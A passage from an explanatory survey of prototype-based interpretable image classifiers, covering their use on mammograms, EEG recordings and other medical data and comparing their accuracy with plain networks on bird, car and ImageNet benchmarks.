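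Fine loss = Σ_i ( Σ_(j of the same margin type) ‖m_i ⊙ S_ij‖ + Σ_(j of another type) ‖S_ij‖ )

Here S_ij is the similarity map of prototype j on image i, and m_i is a mask that is 0 inside the marked area and 1 outside. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two cell by cell, and the double bars take the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a map has a score of 4 on the spikes, 3 on healthy tissue and 0 elsewhere. If the prototype has the correct margin type, the mask erases the 4 and the penalty is 3. If it has another type, both scores count and the penalty is √(16 + 9) = 5. (The real formula enlarges the first map to the size of the image before applying the mask.)

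The network also averages the nine highest scores in each 14 by 14 similarity map, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest. This lets a prototype for spikes respond to several spikes around the same mass. The finished network has 11 prototypes, few enough for a doctor to inspect them all.

Barnett and colleagues tested their prototype network on 78 images from patients not in the training set. To check where the prototypes matched, they measured what share of the top 5% of pixels in each similarity map fell on the lesion, and what share fell on the part of the margin the radiologist had marked. They did the same for Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network.

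| Network | AUROC for margin type | Share on the lesion | Share on the marked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.947 | 45% | 21% |

IAIA-BL classified the margin type correctly in 83% of the images (confidence interval 75% to 92%). It was about as accurate as the ordinary network, and its similarity maps fell on the lesion far more often. This improvement is partly expected, because training rewarded maps that fell on the lesion, and the other two networks were trained without the markings. Still, more than half of the highlighted pixels were outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

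These percentages come from enlarged similarity maps, and the latent patches behind them have wide receptive fields. Training could therefore move a match onto the lesion while the latent patch still carried information from the surrounding tissue. Barnett and colleagues conclude from the low percentages that the other two networks used regions outside the lesion. They may be right, but misplaced maps would also produce low percentages. Changing only the tissue around the lesion would test more directly whether each of the three networks uses that tissue.

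A second step estimates the chance of cancer from the three margin scores alone:

y = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

P(cancer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y − 155)/100))

Each additional point for "spiculated" multiplies the odds of cancer by e^0.06, or about 1.06, and each additional point for "circumscribed" multiplies them by about 0.85. A doctor can follow this calculation and reject it if the margin type is wrong. The AUROC for cancer was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists. The radiologists had more information, but they worked on ordinary computer monitors and do not normally estimate probabilities in their job.

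Carloni also applied ProtoPNet to breast masses and asked an expert radiologist to judge the prototypes, the places they matched and the explanations as a whole. Carloni concluded that the explanations agreed with a radiologist's view. This is encouraging given that the original ProtoPNet failed on Barnett and colleagues' mammograms, but a radiologist's approval measures only plausibility.

### Reading brain recordings with and without a prototype network

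Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, tested whether a prototype network helps medical staff. An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity. In intensive care, some EEG patterns are seizures and others resemble seizures so closely that experts often disagree about which are which. The network assigns a 50-second recording to one of six classes by comparing it with 45 stored recordings, called prototypes. Fifteen of the prototypes belong to two classes and represent patterns between them. Only recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled could become prototypes.

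Each prototype represents a whole recording, so the explanation has no box that could mark the wrong region. Barnett and colleagues say their explanations have perfect fidelity, but acknowledge that this applies only to the network's last steps. A clinician still has to infer how much the height or spacing of the waves contributed to the similarity.

Eight people took part, including doctors, a nurse and an EEG technician, and none was an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The help consisted of a matching prototype and a bar chart of the network's class probabilities. With it, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and every participant improved, by 11 to 39 points. They also took longer, 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

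Practice cannot explain the whole gain. The five people who had help in the second session improved by 27 points on average, and the three who had it in the first session still did 20 points better with help than without.

More seriously, no participant saw the bar chart without the prototype. Participants could have improved by copying the most probable class, especially because Barnett and colleagues had chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed. One participant found the probabilities useful, and another thought the system struggled most with finding comparable recordings. Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which showing clinicians the prediction with saliency maps helped them no more than showing the prediction alone. The EEG study would need the same comparison to attribute its improvement to the prototypes.

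### PIP-Net on medical images

PIP-Net, which uses the channels of its latent patches as prototypes, has produced mixed results in medicine. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues applied it to skin and bone images, and its prototypes revealed that it relied on artefacts. A developer can then delete the suspicious prototypes, although this did not fix Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign network. *PIPNet3D* (2024) extends PIP-Net to detect Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans.

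PIP-Net mostly failed on chest X-rays. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a different self-explaining network, trained PIP-Net to recognise 14 labels and tested it on 668 images. PIP-Net produced meaningful predictions for only two labels, with an AUROC of 0.837 for "no finding" and 0.613 for support devices, where guessing gives 0.5. The other 12 labels scored zero on every measure. An AUROC of zero would normally mean that the network ranked every case the wrong way round, so these zeros more likely mean that it produced no usable scores. One X-ray can have several labels at once, unlike the bird photographs for which PIP-Net was designed, which may have contributed to the failure. A single test in a paper introducing a competing network does not show that PIP-Net cannot work on chest X-rays, but it does show that success on bird photographs does not guarantee success on X-rays.

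### Prototypes from frozen foundation models

Medical datasets are often small, so recent work starts from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data and reused for many tasks. "Frozen" means that the developer leaves their weights unchanged. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, used a frozen vision transformer to classify images from inside the digestive tract. They grouped the latent patches of each class into 5 to 15 clusters and took the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The similarity of a patch f to prototype p_k is

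s_k = 1 − ‖f − p_k‖ / Σ_j ‖f − p_j‖

If a patch lies at distances of 1, 3 and 4 from three prototypes, its similarities to them are 0.875, 0.625 and 0.5. The method rescales these numbers and turns them into words such as "low", "medium" and "high", which appear in short rules. Each patch then counts as a vote for normal or abnormal tissue.

When the transformer had been pretrained on images of the digestive tract, the method came within a few AUROC points of ordinary classifiers that used the same frozen features, and its AUROC on one public dataset was close to 0.99. The gap was wider when the transformer had been pretrained on everyday photographs, so the performance of an interpretable last stage still depends heavily on the features it receives.

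The votes are less informative than they seem, because in the classification tasks every patch of an abnormal image was labelled "abnormal" during training, including patches of healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this can bias the prototypes towards the general appearance of an image. The method also classifies an image as abnormal only if at least half of its patches vote "abnormal", so it can detect a small lesion only by counting healthy-looking patches as abnormal too. For outlining polyps, they avoided the labelling problem by training with exact outlines.

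*DDxBasis* (2026) also explains medical classifiers built on frozen models. It criticises earlier prototype networks because most of them use more than a hundred prototypes and draw on only one layer of the network. Medical prototype networks can work with fewer prototypes, as IAIA-BL does with 11 and the EEG network with 45, though both had few classes to distinguish. *GRAPE* (2026) uses prototype explanations for interactive diagnosis, in which a clinician can respond to the system.

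### From stored images to patients

The results for X-rays, mammograms, EEGs and the digestive tract all come from stored data. In the EEG study, people made decisions with the help of a prototype network, but their decisions did not affect any patients. Barnett and colleagues did not study radiologists using IAIA-BL, leaving that for future work.

Doctors recommend a biopsy for any breast mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so they would recommend one whether a classifier estimates 5% or 95%. Barnett and colleagues argue that doctors need the reasons for the estimate to decide whether a biopsy is necessary. To show that the reasons help, researchers would have to measure whether doctors who see them avoid unnecessary biopsies without missing cancers.

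Saporta and colleagues report that many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show where a suspected disease lies. They warn that misplaced heat maps could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily, and could make doctors distrust correct predictions. The record of older mammogram software is a reason to test these systems in practice. That software marked suspicious areas for radiologists and became widely used, but a 2015 study cited by Barnett and colleagues found that it did not improve diagnosis.

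## What prototype networks cost in accuracy

Computing a saliency map leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't affect its accuracy. A prototype network needs its own training, and it may be less accurate because it must compute every class score from similarities to prototypes. To measure any loss of accuracy fairly, researchers need to compare the prototype network with a plain network that has the same feature extractor, pretraining and image cropping. Few published comparisons match all three.

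### ProtoPNet and its plain counterparts

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNets and plain networks on the same cropped bird photographs. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CUB, averaged over three runs.

| Feature extractor | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
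| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better than the plain network with both versions of VGG and worse with the other four feature extractors. CUB has 5,794 test photographs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gap with DenseNet-121 could therefore be due to chance, but the gaps with the two ResNets are too large for that. On car models, the difference was at most 3 points.

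No single ProtoPNet in the table exceeded 80.2%. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% by adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets, based on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Networks with different feature extractors tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the sum. A person can still read the result as a list of points, but the list now draws on 30 prototypes per species, or 6,000 in all. The 84.8% shows that prototype networks could match good classifiers of the time, such as B-CNN at 85.1%. It does not show whether using prototypes lowers accuracy, because combining plain networks usually helps too, and Chen and colleagues did not report a result for three plain networks together.

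The accuracy figure also depends on cropping each photograph to the bird. For a new photograph, a user would have to draw a box around the bird or run a second network to find it. On full photographs, ProtoPNets with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, about 4 to 6 points lower than on cropped ones. Combining these three raised accuracy to 80.8%. MA-CNN, a classifier that attends to parts of the bird but has no prototypes, scored 86.5% on full photographs.

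### How good is the plain network?

The measured drop in accuracy from using prototypes also depends on how well researchers train the plain network. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, used a simple training recipe with one loss function and altered the photographs only by mirroring them. Their plain networks were much more accurate on CUB than most of those in the original comparison. The table compares them with the plain networks from three other papers.

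| Feature extractor | Chen and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Carretero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 81.2% | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 80.0% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 86.2% | – | 76.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 85.9% | 84.5% | – |

The papers' accuracies for a plain ResNet-152 differ by 10 points, almost three times the largest loss that Chen and colleagues found. Differences in how the photographs were prepared may explain some of this gap. ProtoPNet's advantage with VGG-19 disappears if its 78.0% is compared with a plain-network accuracy of 81.2% instead of 75.1%. Across the five feature extractors that Tan and colleagues tested, ProtoPNet's published accuracy is 3.1 to 8.2 points below that of their plain networks.

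Some later prototype networks are more accurate. TesNet beats the same plain networks by 0.2 to 0.7 points with each of three feature extractors, but trails them by 1.3 points with DenseNet-161 and by 3.5 with ResNet-152.

### Newer prototype networks

Several designs since 2024 report higher accuracy than a plain network with the same feature extractor. These are some of their results on CUB:

| Prototype network | Feature extractor | Plain network | With prototypes |
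|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT (2024) | DeiT-Tiny | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| ProtoViT | CaiT-XXS-24 | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| AMP (2026) | ResNet-34 | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| AMP | ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| OPAL (2026) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| OPAL | ResNet-50 | 72.6% | 80.8% |

Ma and colleagues took the results for the plain networks from the paper that introduced ProtoPFormer instead of training those networks, so ProtoViT and the plain networks may have been trained differently in ways unrelated to prototypes. ProtoViT's reported accuracy also varies between papers. With CaiT-XXS-24, Ma and colleagues report 85.8%, Baniecki and Biecek 87.2%, and Tomczyk and colleagues 82.5%. This spread of 4.7 points is larger than any of ProtoViT's gains in the table.

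AMP, which keeps a species' prototypes at right angles to each other, has a larger advantage. Jia and colleagues used cropped photographs 448 pixels wide and the same pretraining for each pair. (The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, which helps explain its high accuracy.) But their plain ResNet-34 scored lower than the one Chen and colleagues had trained years earlier on photographs half as wide, so it may have been a weak baseline. PMG, a specialised classifier without prototypes, was more accurate than AMP with every feature extractor, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on CUB, which could be chance, and by about 1.5 points on car models.

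Carretero and colleagues trained OPAL and plain networks under the same protocol on five datasets with nine feature extractors. OPAL matched or beat the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons. Its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher on average and never more than 1 point lower. The largest gains came where the plain network did badly, as with ResNet-50 on cars, where accuracy rose from 71.9% to 84.3%. A plain ConvNeXt-Base recognised 82.1% of cars, while the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny recognised 87.8%. The larger network would normally do at least as well as the smaller one, so the shared training recipe probably did not suit some of the plain networks.

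Removing OPAL's components one by one gives a better test of how local explanations affect accuracy. OPAL trains towards a fixed target point for each class, which could help any classifier. Two other components make its explanations local. The channels compete for each latent patch, and the network keeps only each channel's highest value. A version with the fixed targets but without these two components averaged 90.1% over the five datasets, while the full OPAL averaged 90.3%, so making the explanations local did not reduce accuracy in this design. However, adding the same two components to a plain network without fixed targets lowered accuracy on CUB from 84.2% to 54.6%, so their effect depends heavily on the rest of the design.

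Results on birds and cars may also overstate the accuracy of prototype networks, since designers usually develop them on these two datasets. Carretero and colleagues compare eight earlier prototype networks with a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny. The prototype networks were less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. All eight were less accurate on flowers and on dog breeds, where they trailed by 4.5 to 26.4 points. Some of these comparisons may be unfair because the networks may have used different feature extractors. For example, the 79.2% listed for ProtoPNet on CUB is the same as Chen and colleagues' result with ResNet-34.

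### ImageNet and large pretrained networks

Prototype networks have a much weaker record on ImageNet, whose standard task has 1,000 classes of many kinds. Tan and colleagues adapted the published code of four designs to a ResNet-34 that classified 75.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 65.5% with ProtoPNet and to 63.4% with Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape. The other two, TesNet and ProtoPool, ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even with one image at a time.

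These losses of 9.6 and 11.7 points may be overstated, because the researchers ran code written for a few hundred classes and had little reason to tune their competitors' methods. Tomczyk and colleagues also ran a smaller test on ImageNet-S50, which has 50 classes. ProtoPNet scored 94.3%, ProtoViT 95.4% and their own IsoPartFormer 97.7%. They report no score for a plain network on this test, and telling 50 classes apart is far easier than telling 1,000 apart.

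IsoPartFormer, which encodes each part of the object separately, also shows how prototypes perform on a large vision model. Its largest version uses DINOv2 ViT-g, a transformer pretrained without labels. *DINOv3* (2025) gives results for a plain classifier that trains only a weighted sum on top of a frozen transformer of the same kind.

| Dataset | Plain classifier on DINOv2 | IsoPartFormer |
|---|---|---|
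| CUB | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Cars | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| Aircraft | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Pets | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Flowers | 99.7% | 99.6% |

IsoPartFormer and the plain classifier have similar accuracy except on aircraft, but IsoPartFormer had several advantages. Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last 4 of the transformer's 40 blocks, cropped each photograph to the object and averaged the predictions for the photograph and its mirror image. Before retraining, a version with part prototypes and ordinary attention scored 89.9% on CUB, 1.7 points below the plain classifier. This comparison is fairer because the transformer was frozen in both cases, although the cropping still differed.

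Retraining a large model can also damage the prototypes. *DisParQ* (2026) tested two prototype methods on a smaller DINOv2, first with the model frozen and then with each method's published training procedure. Retraining raised ProtoQuant's accuracy but made its parts worse. PIP-Net got worse on both, and the accuracy of a simple classifier on its features fell from 77.8% to 57.6%.

### Prototypes for a finished network

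To avoid retraining altogether, Tan and colleagues split the last layer of a finished network into prototypes. In many networks, the logit for a class is the average of z · v over all latent patches z, where v is the class's list of weights. If v can be written as a sum of k vectors,

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

then the logit is a sum of k terms, one for each vector. If the latent patches of a photograph match three such vectors with average scores of 5, 3 and 2, the logit is 10, exactly as before. The network makes the same predictions, and so keeps its accuracy.

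Any split of v would preserve the logit, including a meaningless one, so the method has to find vectors that correspond to parts. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It collects the latent patches of a class's training photographs and approximates them as sums of k vectors with no negative entries. Because these vectors can only add up and never cancel, they tend to separate parts such as the head, wing and belly.
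2. It multiplies each vector by a number, chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to v.
3. It divides the remainder among the vectors, so that the sum equals v exactly. The optimisation favours a division in which each share produces a heat map resembling that of the vector it joins.

The network relies mostly on the remainder to tell classes apart. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the initial prototypes alone classified only 16.4% of photographs correctly with three per class and 28.4% with ten. Adding the remainder restored the full 75.1%. A reader sees a heat map over the bird's head, but much of what distinguishes the species may lie in the remainder, which is constrained only to highlight similar places.

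The resulting prototypes each match the same body part fairly consistently. On CUB with ResNet-34, 62.3% of them passed Huang and colleagues' consistency test, compared with 53.3% for TesNet and 15.1% for ProtoPNet. But they are directions in the latent space, not stored patches of training photographs, so the network does not compare a new bird with any particular bird from the training set.

Tan and colleagues' method keeps accuracy the same only if the network already averages its latent patches. Vision transformers often classify from a separate token that gathers information from the whole image. The ViT-Base they tested on ImageNet scored 80.7% with this token and 76.3% with averaged patches, so using their method on this model lowers accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

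Keeping a network's accuracy does not by itself make the added prototypes useful, as the poor results of EPIC's user study on birds showed.

### Is a trade-off necessary?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that such a large set is likely to contain at least one that people can understand. She does not claim that every interpretable model is as accurate as every opaque one. Finding an understandable model may take more effort, but a developer who can follow a model's reasoning can also spot and correct errors in the data, which may improve accuracy.

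ProtoPNet's accuracy losses on ImageNet do not refute Rudin's view, because a better design might avoid them. This also makes her view hard to test, since its defenders can answer any failure by saying that nobody has found the right model yet. Rudin co-authored both ProtoPNet and ProtoViT, whose results on birds and cars support her view, subject to the reservations about the plain networks. OPAL's results are stronger evidence because they separate the effect of local explanations from that of other changes and come from a different research group.

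These networks may not be interpretable. Ma and colleagues call a prototype network inherently interpretable if people can understand its prototypes directly and check all of its calculations. ProtoViT with DeiT-Small has about 22 million parameters, nearly all of them in the feature extractor, whose calculations nobody can check by eye. A prototype network could therefore keep its accuracy because the feature extractor does the difficult processing in a form that people cannot read, leaving only an easy last step to the prototypes. ProtoViT can recognise birds with prototypes taken from cars, which fits this explanation.

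The isolation tests by Tomczyk and colleagues support the objection more directly. When ProtoViT had to rely only on the regions it displayed, it lost nearly all its accuracy on both birds and cars. Its normal accuracy therefore does not show that those regions are enough to classify the images.

IsoPartFormer gives a better estimate of how much such a restriction has to lower accuracy, since isolating its parts led to a loss of at most 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars. Sum-of-Parts, a classifier that already encoded groups of features separately, improved from 80.5% to 87.9% on CUB when retrained with its parts isolated. On these datasets, then, a network can be restricted to the evidence it shows and lose at most a few points of accuracy. But IsoPartFormer still passes each part through an opaque transformer, so the results do not show that a network people could understand from the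 pixels onward would be as accurate.

### Training, memory and robustness

Tan and colleagues trained their plain networks in one stage with one loss. ProtoViT needs four stages, and the first adds four penalties to the ordinary loss, each with a weight that the developer must set. Ma and colleagues also expanded CUB to about 1,200 altered photographs per species, roughly 40 times the original number. Each of the eight earlier networks that Carretero and colleagues surveyed needs several stages of training, extra penalties or both. OPAL needs neither, but its prototypes are not patches of real photographs.

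The number of prototypes grows with the number of classes. At ProtoPNet's usual ten per class, ImageNet requires 10,000, which is more than anyone would inspect. Lin and Wright found that many of ProtoPNet's prototypes repeat one another, and using fewer doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. OPAL with one prototype per class averaged 1 point lower in accuracy than a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, but versions with three, five or ten averaged 1.25 points higher.

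Making explanations more robust can reduce accuracy much more. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets to resist small changes designed to move a match, accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. Plain networks also lose accuracy in this kind of training, so the whole loss cannot be attributed to the prototypes. Restricting where prototypes may match has a smaller effect. Lin and Wright's network was most accurate, at 82.0%, when they allowed 20% to 25% of a prototype's activation to fall on the background without penalty. Limits below 10% reduced accuracy, perhaps because they excluded useful patches at the bird's edge.

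Prototype networks also differ in how much accuracy they lose under attack. When Ma and colleagues ran the test in which an attacker changes only the pixels outside a prototype's box, ProtoViT's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, from 85.4% to 82.8%, whereas ProtoPNet's had fallen by 8.2 points. The two networks used different feature extractors, so the difference may not be due to their prototypes.

### How much accuracy would people give up?

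In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the one with explanations. On average, participants said it would have to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses (such as identifying birds for education), 8.2 points for medium-risk uses (such as automatic grocery checkout), and 10.9 points for high-risk uses (such as interpreting scenes for a self-driving car).

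By this standard, ProtoPNet's loss of up to 3.5 points on birds in the original comparison would be acceptable, but its loss of 9.6 points on ImageNet would be acceptable only for high-risk uses. However, the averages cover all four methods in HIVE, including Grad-CAM, which does not reduce accuracy, so they do not measure how much accuracy people would give up for prototypes in particular.

The answers were also hypothetical, and participants may not have considered that a fall from 95% to 84.1% accuracy more than triples the number of errors. People would have to catch most of the additional errors to be better off, but with every method in the study, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions they saw.
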